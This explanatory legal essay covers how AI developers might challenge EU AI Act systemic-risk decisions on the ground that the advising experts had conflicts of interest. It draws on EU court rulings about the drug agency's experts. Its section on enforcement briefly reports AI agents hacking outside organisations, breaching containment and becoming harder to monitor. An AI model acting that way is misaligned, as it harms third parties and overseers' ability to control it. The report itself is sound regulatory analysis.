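# Legal challenges to AI risk decisions based on experts' conflicts of interest

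## How AI risk decisions are made and how they can be challenged

A designation is a formal decision that puts an AI model, or the company behind it, in a risk category that carries duties or restrictions. Officials rarely have the technical knowledge to make such a decision alone, so they turn to outside specialists, who advise on which models are dangerous, test them and interpret the results. Few people can do this work, and many of those who can have worked for an AI developer, hold contracts with one of its rivals or depend on the same funders. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could affect the expert's impartiality in the matter, though it does not prove bias. A developer may still argue in court that the tie made the whole decision unlawful. Whether that argument succeeds depends a good deal on who decided what, at which step, and on whose advice.

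Most of the law on experts' conflicts of interest comes from other industries. Courts have ruled on experts who assessed medicines, chemicals, cigarettes, vaccines and failing banks. For AI, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out the steps of a risk decision, and those steps show where an expert's conflict of interest could open the decision to legal challenge.

### The decision chain in the AI Act

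The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, advises the Office. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but did not change the articles on the decision chain. It also gave the AI Office separate inspection and fining powers over some AI systems, which are the products companies build on models.

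In the Act, systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article, also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can change this threshold. Applying it is a matter of counting, so experts' conflicts of interest would give little ground for a challenge here.

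Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. According to recital 112 of the Act, developers can know in advance because they allocate computing power before training. With the notification, a developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden is on the developer, so the Commission rejects arguments it finds too weak, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

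The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users. Weighing these takes judgment, which advisers help provide. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, so a designation can also affect the developer's reputation.

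The panel can formally warn the Commission by issuing a qualified alert. Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51, and it must give the facts and its reasons. A separate 2025 regulation requires a simple majority of all members, according to Springlex's copy of *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes. A single member with a conflict of interest would therefore decide the outcome only in a close vote, but could also sway colleagues beforehand. The alert does not bind the Commission, which may investigate or take no further action after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit.

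The Commission normally starts an investigation by requesting documents. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information necessary to check compliance. The panel can also prompt a request if it substantiates why it needs the information for its own tasks. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

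If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 after consulting the Board. It may do so to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert. The Commission can have outside experts, including panel members, do the testing. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Testers can get access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch what the testers do.

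The same regulation requires the Commission to vet these experts, taking into account any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with others, earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer concerned or any other developer. Each expert must declare interests, and the developer may submit reasoned objections. But the Commission can end an appointment because of such an objection only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. This is far harder than raising a legitimate doubt, which is roughly what EU courts look for. A developer whose objection failed could well raise it again in court. The regulation also allows the Commission to appoint panel members directly, without a call for applications, and it does not stop a member who voted for an alert from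 running the evaluation that follows.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to a serious and substantiated concern. If that evaluation is invalid, the request loses its basis. A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. On 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded journalists that recall was available in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

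In the last step, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 covers intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, failure to supply information or access, and failure to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the July 2026 regulation, the developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can access the file. The file does not include the scientific panel's internal documents. In urgent cases, if the Commission provisionally finds an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, up to keeping a model off the market, before it opens fine proceedings.

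### Where enforcement stands

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview. Within weeks, the Commission used its new powers to send leading developers a first round of requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, which Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations over the summer. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, so the first lawsuit under these powers may well concern the Act's scope rather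 than experts.

The panel met the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 9 October and has since contributed questions to the requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

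The only enforcement steps made public so far are requests for information. The European Commission's account, dated 25 November, mentions no designation decision, formal evaluation, fine or court case. At that time, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that the signatories saw none of these under way.

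### Three tests for bias

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person, companies included, the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially. EU judges have drawn two separate requirements from this right, and English judges have their own test. The same example can illustrate all three. Suppose an expert who helps the AI Office decide whether to designate a model from company A has some link to its rival, company B.

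Subjective impartiality is the absence of actual bias or personal prejudice in the person deciding or advising. To prove that an expert lacked it, company A would need something like a message in which the expert promised to get the model designated regardless of the test results. Such evidence seldom surfaces, and is even less likely to here because the panel's internal documents are closed.

Objective impartiality requires a body to offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, whatever its members actually did. Suppose an expert did paid work for company B last year and then wrote the main assessment of company A's model, and nobody at the AI Office had checked for such ties. Company A could win a challenge even if the assessment was fair, because the Office had no safeguard that would let an outsider rule out bias.

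The English-law test for apparent bias is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. This imaginary observer knows all the relevant facts, which can help either side. The observer would probably see no problem if the expert's only link to company B were a pension fund that holds a few of its shares, but would probably see a real possibility of bias if the expert had applied for a job there during the assessment.

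The English test and objective impartiality overlap a good deal, since neither requires the developer to prove what anyone was thinking. But an English judge asks how the situation would look to the observer, while an EU judge pays more attention to the safeguards the institution had or lacked. EU courts would apply the Charter to the Commission and its AI Office, and the English test would matter for a British regulator.

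### The route to the EU courts

The EU courts can review all decisions that the Commission takes under the AI Act, as recital 169 confirms (in Mishcon de Reya's edition). The general rules for such lawsuits are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under its Article 263, a claimant can bring an action for annulment, asking the court to cancel a decision. Companies start in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

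The company to which the Commission addressed the decision can always sue, whether it is European or American. Anyone else has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, the Court of Justice has read "individually" very strictly, requiring the decision to single the claimant out much as it singles out the addressee. A rival who believes that experts friendly to a competitor treated its model too leniently would have difficulty establishing standing, and a campaign group would have even more.

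The claimant has two months from notification of the decision, plus a fixed ten days for distance, after which the decision is final. A developer that accepts a designation and is fined a year later for neglecting the resulting duties will generally be too late to challenge the designation. This is a particular problem for conflicts of interest, because experts' ties often come to light slowly. A claimant who has sued in time can add a new argument if the facts behind it emerge during the case, but one who has not sued can only request reassessment under Article 52. The request must rest on reasons that have arisen since the designation and bear on whether the model still presents systemic risk. An old tie that has only just become public will not easily meet those conditions.

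A claimant also has to challenge the right act. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), IBM tried to challenge the charges that the Commission had sent it at the start of a competition case. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because claimants can only contest acts whose binding legal effects change their legal position, not steps that merely prepare a final decision. Otherwise, judges would rule on questions that the Commission had not yet decided, and companies could stall an investigation by suing over each letter. A qualified alert, an evaluator's report and a set of preliminary findings all look like preparatory steps.

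Some steps short of a designation or fine can probably be challenged in court too. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission demands access to a model through a formal decision with a time limit, and it also orders interim measures by decision. It is less clear whether requests for information can be challenged. In the new rules on AI systems, the European Parliament and Council separated simple requests, which a company may decline to answer, from requests by decision, which must mention the right to go to court. Article 91 does not make this distinction. A developer must answer a request under it or risk a fine. That is a fair argument that the request is binding, but no ruling has settled the point.

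The second half of the *IBM* rule, which matters more for experts' conflicts of interest, lets a claimant who cannot challenge a preparatory step on its own raise every defect in it against the final decision. In *Artegodan* (2002), a dispute over slimming drugs, the General Court (then the Court of First Instance) accepted that it could examine the lawfulness of the scientific committee's opinion on which the Commission had relied, including whether the experts had explained how their findings led to their conclusions. If a conflict of interest on the scientific panel affected an alert or an evaluation, a claimant could likewise raise it against the designation or corrective measure based on that step. Courts normally annul a decision for a procedural defect only if the outcome might have been different without it. The 2024 *Hopveus* judgment addresses how strictly judges apply that condition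 to a conflicted expert.

Under Article 278 of the Treaty, suing does not stop the decision from taking effect, but the court can suspend it if the circumstances require. To get a suspension, the claimant must show that its case is not obviously weak and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment. The judge then weighs the interests on both sides. Lost revenue usually does not count as irreparable harm, since money can make up for it later, unless the company's survival is at stake. Claimants have sometimes done better when the threatened harm was the disclosure of confidential information, and this might help a developer ordered to open up its source code or weights. The Commission would point to public safety in response. Annulment cases often take well over a year, so a designated developer could usually ask for its six-month reassessment long before judgment.

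### Why a developer would attack the procedure

A developer that thinks its model harmless would presumably like a judge to say so. EU judges are very unlikely to. Where a decision rests on complex scientific assessment, they do not put their own view in place of the authority's, and they annul it on substance only for manifest error. The claimant has to bring evidence strong enough to make the authority's assessment implausible; showing that other experts would have come out differently does not suffice. This is not a free pass for the regulator. Since *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice has required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it can support the conclusion. But in a young science with few agreed methods, a competent regulator will usually clear that bar. (Fines are an exception in one respect: under Article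 101 the court may cancel, reduce or increase the amount as it sees fit.)

Courts do not defer in this way on whether the process was fair. In the leading case, Technische Universität München had imported a microscope from Japan and wanted it exempted from customs duty, which was allowed only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission followed the view of a group of experts that one did, and refused the exemption. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid without deciding whether the two microscopes were equivalent. Nothing showed that the experts knew the fields in which the university would use the instrument, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the Commission had given inadequate reasons. The Court said that procedural guarantees matter more when an authority has more discretion, and that these guarantees include the duty to examine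 all the relevant facts carefully and impartially.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous capabilities. When the model refused a task, the company scored the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Both that choice and its opposite are defensible. Suppose that an evaluator working for the Commission scored refusals the same way, and that the Commission demanded costly safeguards because of the result. To have a court reject the scoring method, the developer would have to show that it was implausible. Both sides would call expert witnesses, and the judges would be inclined to defer to the regulator. To show that the evaluator had a contract with a competitor eight months earlier, the developer would need a copy of the contract. It would still have to persuade the court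 that the tie raised a legitimate doubt about the evaluator's impartiality, but judges consider themselves well able to decide that question.

Annulment achieves less for the developer than it may seem to, because it usually leaves the authority free to decide again. The Commission could appoint different experts, repeat the evaluation and reach the same result. By then the model might well be obsolete. But annulment would cancel the original decision from the day the Commission took it, which would remove the basis for any fine for disobeying that decision in the meantime.

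## Linoladiol and Aplidin: two early rulings on the EU drug agency's experts

The EU approves medicines through a process much like the one for AI models, in which experts assess and the Commission decides. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) carries out the scientific assessment through its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which gives an opinion on each medicine. One CHMP member, the rapporteur, leads the work, and the committee can also consult a scientific advisory group, a standing panel of specialists in one field of medicine. The Commission can depart from the CHMP's opinion, but it rarely does and must give detailed reasons. The people who shape the opinion therefore have a large influence on the decision, and companies have challenged unfavourable decisions in court because of who those people were.

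### The Linoladiol rapporteur

Linoladiol N is a hormone cream for menopausal women with vaginal atrophy. Germany authorised it in 1978, but the country's drug regulator, BfArM, refused to renew the authorisation in 2005. Dr. August Wolff, the company that held the authorisation, sued, lost in 2009 and appealed. In May 2012, while the appeal was pending, the German authorities referred the cream to the CHMP, which chose a BfArM employee as its chief rapporteur.

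The German appeal court annulled BfArM's refusal in March 2013, and BfArM renewed the authorisation that July, but the EU procedure continued. In August 2014 the Commission ordered the member states to limit treatment to four weeks and rule out repeat use. Wolff and Remedia, the cream's manufacturer, challenged the whole decision except a rule that the cream was for vaginal use only. They lost in the General Court in 2016 but won on appeal in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 27 March 2019* (2019), better known as *August Wolff*.

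The Court reasoned that BfArM and the CHMP had to make the same kind of findings, because both were judging the cream's quality, safety and efficacy to decide whether it should stay on the market. BfArM had already reached its own conclusion, was defending it in court, and had then referred the matter to the CHMP. The Court said outsiders could legitimately think that BfArM was still pursuing its own interests and that its employees might not act impartially.

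The Commission replied that this rapporteur was only one of four who worked on the cream, and that two others took over for the re-examination Wolff had requested. The Court rejected this argument because a rapporteur has an important role and personal responsibilities in preparing the opinion. The Commission also pointed to a rule that forbids member states to give CHMP members instructions incompatible with their tasks, but the Court found that this could not dispel the doubt either. The CHMP could not claim to be unaware of the refusal or the lawsuit, since Germany had mentioned both in its request for an opinion.

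Wolff also tried to show actual bias, pointing out that the rapporteur had recommended revoking the authorisation while the CHMP as a whole took a milder view. This is weak evidence, since the rapporteur may simply have read the data differently, but the Court of Justice never had to consider it. The Court held that, to show a lack of objective impartiality, it is enough for "a legitimate doubt to arise which cannot be dispelled". Neither the milder outcome nor the fact that the Commission, rather than the CHMP, took the decision made it lawful. When several EU bodies have their own roles in a procedure, each must be objectively impartial, and a failure by one can make the final decision unlawful.

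The Court annulled the restrictions only for the authorisations that Wolff and Remedia held, because the two companies had no standing to sue for other firms on the Commission's list. The rule on vaginal use stayed in place because nobody had challenged it. The judges did not decide whether longer or repeated treatment was safe, and the EMA had to redo its safety review, according to Brizmohun (2019), in *Doubts Over Impartiality Trigger New EMA Estradiol Cream Safety Review*. Oppenhoff (2019), the law firm that represented Wolff, said that patients could go on using the cream as before. This relief took more than four years to arrive because the General Court's president had refused to suspend the decision in December 2014.

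### A national official in the same position on AI

Suppose a national AI regulator orders a developer to withdraw a chatbot because the model behind it is too dangerous, and the developer sues. While the case is pending, the regulator urges the AI Office to designate the model as posing systemic risk, and one of the regulator's engineers drafts the technical assessment on which the Commission relies. These facts would parallel those of *August Wolff*, which concerned a cream, so the developer would have a strong case.

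The developer's case would be weaker if the facts were slightly different. If the regulator had acted because the chatbot leaked personal data, it would have decided a different question from that of systemic risk, and the Court's comparison of the two procedures would no longer favour the developer. If the regulator had merely referred the model, without an earlier decision or a lawsuit to defend, the developer's chances would be uncertain. The Commission argued in *August Wolff* that, under earlier General Court rulings, a rapporteur's employment by the referring authority is irrelevant without some further circumstance. The Court of Justice did not reject that argument in general terms. It relied on all the circumstances together and did not say which were essential.

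The official's role also matters, because a member of the scientific panel who only votes on a qualified alert has much less influence than the member who drafts it. A developer would have an easier case against the drafter, though a court might still be troubled by an ordinary member whose employer was in litigation with the developer.

*August Wolff* is less useful for challenging an expert who has only expressed an opinion, because the doubt about impartiality in that case arose from the expert's employer having a decision to defend. Many specialists in AI risk have published views on which models are dangerous, and if a court disqualified them all, the AI Office would have few people to consult. A developer would need to show that the expert had something closer to a prior commitment on the model in question.

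The Commission can easily avoid the problem by asking someone from another country's regulator to write the assessment. A developer that notices the overlap would do well to report it in writing at once, because the Commission would then find it hard to claim that it did not know. A successful lawsuit might not help other developers. If the Commission designated three developers' models based on the same flawed assessment and only one developer sued in time, the other two designations would presumably stand, as the restrictions did for the other companies in *August Wolff*.

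### Aplidin: the refusal and the first judgment

In the next case, the specialists sat in an advisory group, further from the decision, and worked for a university hospital instead of a regulator. PharmaMar, a Spanish company, had developed Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and applied for EU authorisation in September 2016. Its main study compared Aplidin plus a steroid with the steroid alone in 255 patients. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025), Aplidin gave patients only about one more month before the disease got worse. The study did not sufficiently show that they lived longer, and severe side effects were more frequent.

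In December 2017 the CHMP recommended refusing to authorise Aplidin. PharmaMar exercised its right to ask the CHMP to re-examine the opinion and consult an advisory group. The scientific advisory group for oncology met on 7 March 2018, with five core members, six additional experts and two patient representatives. Two weeks later the CHMP confirmed its opinion, and on 17 July 2018 the Commission refused the authorisation. PharmaMar sued that October, objecting to two professors in the group. The General Court's *Pharma Mar v Commission* (2020) describes their ties in detail.

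Both professors worked for the same university institute and university hospital. The hospital housed a cell therapy centre that made medicines for drug companies. One of these medicines, CellProtect, was a potential rival to Aplidin and was also being tested there in early trials. One professor, an oncologist, chaired the meeting. The chair's duties included leading the discussion, summarising the group's answers for the CHMP, proposing the additional experts and making sure that none of them had a conflict of interest. The other professor, a haematologist, was one of those additional experts and had declared consultancy work on CellProtect and a role as an investigator in trials of two more rival drugs. PharmaMar complained that the EMA had drawn the wrong conclusions from the professors' declarations, but did not dispute that both had filled them in honestly.

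The EMA had judged the declarations by its October 2016 policy on competing interests. The policy barred people with a current job at a pharmaceutical company. It defined such a company as one whose focus is to research, develop, make or sell medicines, and included any organisation that controls or is controlled by such a company. The definition exempted independent researchers and research organisations, including universities. Work on rival products mattered only for people in leading roles, such as rapporteurs, and only if there were just one or two rivals. The Commission said the policy did not bar experts from advisory group meetings because of work on a rival drug.

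The General Court annulled the refusal on 28 October 2020. Everyone agreed that the cell therapy centre was itself a pharmaceutical company under the policy. PharmaMar produced documents showing that the hospital ran the centre. The Commission said it understood the centre to be a separate entity, but admitted it had no evidence of this. The judges held that, once PharmaMar had offered strong evidence of a conflict of interest, the Commission had to remove the doubt. The hospital counted as a pharmaceutical company because it controlled one, so both professors were employees of a pharmaceutical company. The haematologist's work on rival drugs increased the doubt.

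The Commission also argued that none of this could affect the refusal, since the advisory group only gave advice, took no part in the CHMP's deliberations, and met only at PharmaMar's request. The General Court disagreed. It held that the duty to be impartial extends to the experts an institution consults, even if their advice is not binding. The CHMP had taken the group's opinion into account and reproduced it in full in its report, so the opinion could have influenced the outcome, and PharmaMar did not have to show that it had. The judges also gave weight to the oncologist's role as chair.

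### University hospitals and the agency's discretion

According to PharmaMar, the Commission and the EMA chose not to appeal because they wanted to start a new review quickly. Germany and Estonia appealed instead, and the Netherlands and the EMA itself supported them. PharmaMar called the appeals pointless, but a member state may appeal against a General Court judgment without showing that the judgment affects it. An AI developer that wins against the Commission and persuades it not to appeal may therefore still have to defend the judgment against a government that worries about losing its experts.

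Germany and Estonia won on the definition of a pharmaceutical company in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023). The EMA's exemption for research organisations did not mention university hospitals, but its list of examples began with "including" and so was not complete. The Court thought the exemption covered university hospitals too. Such hospitals treat patients, teach and do research, mostly without seeking profit, and do not market medicines.

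The Court also held that a hospital keeps the exemption even if it controls a unit that meets the definition of a pharmaceutical company, because the EMA had written the exemption without exceptions. University hospitals often have a small unit like this, since some treatments spoil quickly or have to be made from the patient's own tissue. Estonia told the judges that four of the 4,656 workers at its only university hospital, in Tartu, made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, Germany's largest university hospital, at most 100 of 20,900 did. Treating all the staff of such hospitals as drug company employees would risk a shortage of experts, especially on rare diseases and advanced therapies.

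The Court held, however, that the unit itself is still a pharmaceutical company, so people who work for it, or who "more broadly, collaborate" with it, cannot advise the EMA.

The more general legal question was who decides what counts as a conflict of interest. EU legislation bars the EMA's experts from having financial or other interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality, but leaves the details to the EMA, which must also provide the best possible scientific advice. These two duties are in tension because the people who know most about a disease tend to have worked with the companies that make drugs for it. The Court of Justice concluded that the EMA has broad discretion to balance them, including by setting the criteria for impartiality. It found that the General Court had upset that balance by reading the EMA's definition too widely.

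This helps the AI Office, which faces the same trade-off with a smaller pool of experts. But the discretion has limits. Nine months later, in *Hopveus*, the Court of Justice ruled that an expert could give rise to a legitimate doubt even if the EMA's rules allowed them to take part. In the 2023 judgment, the point about university hospitals was enough to overturn the General Court's judgment, so the Court of Justice did not rule on the haematologist's rival products, the burden of proof or how much influence the two professors had. It sent the case back to the General Court.

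### Revocation, a new review and withdrawal

The General Court never ruled again on whether the refusal was lawful. On 28 June 2024, while the case was pending, the European Commission withdrew the refusal. It explained in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024* (2024) that the advisory group had included an expert who had been involved in developing a rival product, as the EMA's rules then allowed. In light of *Hopveus*, the Commission wanted to avoid any doubt about the objective impartiality of the assessment. It did not find that the expert had been biased.

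The description fits the haematologist but not the oncologist who chaired the meeting, whose only tie in the General Court's account was to the employer. The chair had the more influential role, but after the 2023 judgment a job at a university hospital was no longer a strong argument for a conflict of interest. The Commission relied instead on an ordinary member's own work on a rival drug. That distinction comes from a Commission decision rather than a judgment, so it is only modest evidence of what a court would have done.

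Because the refusal was no longer in force, the General Court declared that it had nothing left to decide. Although the only judgment in PharmaMar's favour no longer stood, the court ordered the Commission to pay the company's costs in both courts, as European Biotechnology's *EC ordered to pay cost of PharmaMar vs EMA case* reported. Germany, Estonia, the Netherlands and the EMA had to bear their own costs.

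The Commission sent the case back to the EMA to resume from the point where the irregularity had occurred. The CHMP's opinion of December 2017 predated the advisory group's meeting, so it remained valid. PharmaMar would get a second re-examination of a negative opinion rather than a new assessment. *Deadly prices* (Miñano, 2024), an article by the journalism group Investigate Europe, reports that the EMA said it had already concluded twice that Aplidin's benefits did not outweigh its risks.

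The re-examination took almost a year to restart. In May 2025 the European Medicines Agency's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2025) announced that the Commission had asked for it to resume, and the CHMP discussed an update on it in June. On 23 July 2025, PharmaMar withdrew its application. Its letter, *Withdrawal of plitidepsin (Aplidin) 2 mg, power for solution for infusion* (2025), cites a change in marketing strategy and reserves the right to apply again. It is not known whether PharmaMar expected another refusal.

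Seven years after the refusal, Aplidin still had no authorisation, and no court had settled whether the advisory group was impartial. The delay might discourage an AI developer more than the result. PharmaMar waited nearly six years from its lawsuit to the revocation, and ChatGPT has existed for only four. A developer could at least keep a designated model on the market during the wait, as long as it fulfilled the extra duties, whereas PharmaMar could not sell Aplidin without an authorisation.

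### Academics whose universities take developers' money

AI developers support universities with grants, gifts, free computing time and joint laboratories. The difficulty usually arises when a professor assesses a model from company A while the professor's university takes money from A's rival, company B. The 2023 judgment protects such a professor, but how much depends on how closely the professor is connected to the funding.

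A computer scientist might work at a university where B has paid for a new economics institute. If a hospital that controls a drug-making unit does not count as a drug company, a university that receives a gift from an AI company should not count as an AI company either. A could object that a donor may influence the university, whereas in Aplidin the hospital controlled the unit. The distinction is fair, but a gift rarely amounts to control, and the Court's worry about a shortage of experts applies at least as strongly to AI. A challenge based on this tie alone would probably fail.

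The professor would be safer still if the AI Office had a written rule, because the Court of Justice was upholding a choice that the EMA had made and published, in a sentence that exempted all research organisations. Without a similar sentence, judges would apply the general test of whether there was a legitimate doubt, and the 2023 judgment would support the professor but not settle the question. The form of the appointment could also matter, since the Commission has to look at an outside evaluator's recent contracts with developers. A contract between B and any department would seem to count if the Commission hires the university, but one signed by another department probably would not if it hires the professor personally.

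The outcome is less clear if B funds the professor's own laboratory. The ban on people who collaborate with a drug-making unit concerned units that were themselves drug companies. A university laboratory with a grant is not an AI company, but its members may well be collaborating with one. A would have a good argument if the grant paid the professor's salary or was due for renewal during the assessment, and a much weaker one if it had ended years before. The outcome is clearer for a professor who works at a university start-up that sells AI models. That professor is in the same position as the cell therapy centre's staff and would be excluded under rules like the EMA's, but colleagues not involved in the start-up could still advise.

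A university post also does not protect professors from challenge if they themselves work on a rival's product. The Aplidin haematologist, like the chair, worked for a university hospital, but the Commission still revoked the refusal after *Hopveus* because of an expert's work on a rival drug. A professor whom B pays to help develop or test its next model would be open to a similar challenge when assessing A's model.

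Under its policy, the EMA treated an expert's interest in a rival drug as a problem only where there were one or two rivals. It assumed that when many drugs compete, no single company gains much from another's failure. Only a few more companies than that make the most capable AI models, so the AI Office could not safely assume that competition makes a professor's tie to one of them harmless.

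## Hopveus: the ruling that one conflicted expert is enough

When the Court of Justice sent the Aplidin case back in 2023, it did not say whether an ordinary advisory group member's conflict of interest can make a refusal unlawful. It answered that question on 14 March 2024 in a case about another refused drug, *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), better known as *Hopveus*. The Court held that one member with a conflict of interest is enough, whatever that member said or did. This is probably the most useful EU ruling for an AI developer that objects to one expert, but it is easy to misread because the Court annulled the refusal for a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest.

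### The refused drug and the two experts

In June 2018, D & A Pharma, a company in Paris, applied for a conditional EU authorisation to sell Hopveus as a treatment for alcohol dependence. This would have let it market the drug while it collected more evidence. The CHMP gave a negative opinion in October 2019. D & A Pharma requested a re-examination and asked the committee to consult its scientific advisory group on psychiatry. The CHMP instead convened an ad hoc group, with members picked for this one drug, but stopped the group's work before the experts had given an opinion. D & A Pharma attributed this to irregularities it had complained about. The CHMP then convened a second ad hoc group.

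The second group met on 6 April 2020, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Minutes for the meeting on 28-30 April 2020* (2020). At the end of that month the CHMP again recommended refusal, by 25 votes out of 28. The Commission refused the authorisation on 6 July.

The scientific case against Hopveus looked strong. The European Medicines Agency's *Conclusiones científicas y motivos para la denegación*, annexed to the Commission's decision, describes trials with too few patients and no clear, statistically significant results. Some analyses suggested a benefit, but the company had not planned its subgroup analyses in advance, which makes such findings much less reliable. Patients might also abuse the drug or swap one addiction for another. The CHMP said it had considered the ad hoc group's views, and it cited the group's point that treating these patients outside hospital would not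 be feasible in some member states.

D & A Pharma objected to two members of the ad hoc group, whom the judges called Expert A and Expert B. Expert A was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Expert B was the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) of a late-stage European trial of another drug for alcohol dependence, Adial Pharmaceuticals' AD04. Neither had a leading role in the group. The General Court dismissed the company's lawsuit in March 2022, and D & A Pharma appealed.

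### The case for letting them take part

The EMA and the Commission argued, reasonably, that the EMA was best placed to judge which interests matter. The EMA had worked out its rules on conflicts of interest with some care. In its 2016 policy, it classed consultancy for a drug company as a direct interest, subject to the strictest limits, and running a company's trial as an indirect one. A table showed what people with each kind of interest could do in each role.

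Under that table, someone who advised a company in general, or on several medicines, could not join an advisory group. Someone who advised on an individual medicine could join, but had to stay out of procedures involving the "relevant medicinal product". A principal investigator could discuss the relevant product, but not take part in the final deliberations or the vote. The EMA and the Commission took the relevant product to be the one the expert worked on, so on their reading neither expert had to stay out of the Hopveus procedure. D & A Pharma argued that Expert A advised on several medicines and should have been excluded. The EMA replied that Expert A had declared exactly which individual medicines the work concerned.

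The EMA and the Commission also argued that the other members guarded against one person's bias, because the group had deliberated and adopted its conclusions collectively. They cited judgments from 2008 and 2009 in which the Court had rejected objections to judges who had already dealt with an earlier round of the same dispute. They said *August Wolff* was different because the rapporteur in that case had led the assessment.

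Finally, they pointed out that D & A Pharma had never claimed the policy itself was unlawful. If the experts had complied with a valid policy, the company seemed to have little left to argue. The General Court had agreed with them on all the main points.

### Why one member is enough

The Court of Justice reasoned that the ad hoc group's opinion could be decisive for the EMA's opinion, and through it for the Commission's decision. It added that any member might in some circumstances have considerable influence on the group's discussion. The Court concluded that if even one member has a conflict of interest, the procedure does not offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about bias. It did not require evidence that the member had swayed the group, or that the group had swayed the CHMP.

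The Court then rejected the defence of collective deliberation. A joint opinion does not cancel the influence that one member may have had on the others. For example, an expert with a tie to a rival might persuade the group that a trial measured the wrong outcome, and the others might endorse that criticism unanimously and in good faith. Their vote would not show whether they would have thought of the criticism themselves or given it the same weight.

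The Court found that the two older judgments did not help the EMA because they did not concern a conflict arising from someone's activities outside the proceedings. This distinction is reasonable, since a judge who hears a dispute for the second time may be reluctant to change position but does not work for a company that stands to gain from the result.

The Court also refused to limit the rule to chairs and rapporteurs, since other people can affect a discussion too. This went further than its ruling in *August Wolff*. In a small group of specialists, the person who knows most about the question may well have the most influence, and may also have the closest ties to industry.

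D & A Pharma had no evidence that either expert had said anything biased. The General Court counted this against the company, although it accepted that nobody could determine how much influence the two experts had. The Court of Justice called this an error, because the experts' conduct was irrelevant to objective impartiality and the group's discussions were confidential anyway. The AI scientific panel's internal documents are also confidential.

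These points largely settle how judges apply the usual condition that a procedural defect must have been capable of changing the outcome. The Court treated a conflicted expert's potential influence as sufficient and said that the conflict "substantially vitiates the procedure". Under the Court's reasoning, the defect would have remained even if the Commission had argued that the weak trials and the CHMP's large majority made refusal inevitable.

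The rule is strict, since one expert's conflict of interest may invalidate the work of a dozen careful colleagues. But the authority chooses the experts, sees their declarations of interests and keeps their discussions secret. It can avoid a conflict much more easily than a company can prove its effects afterwards, which seems a good reason to make the authority bear the risk.

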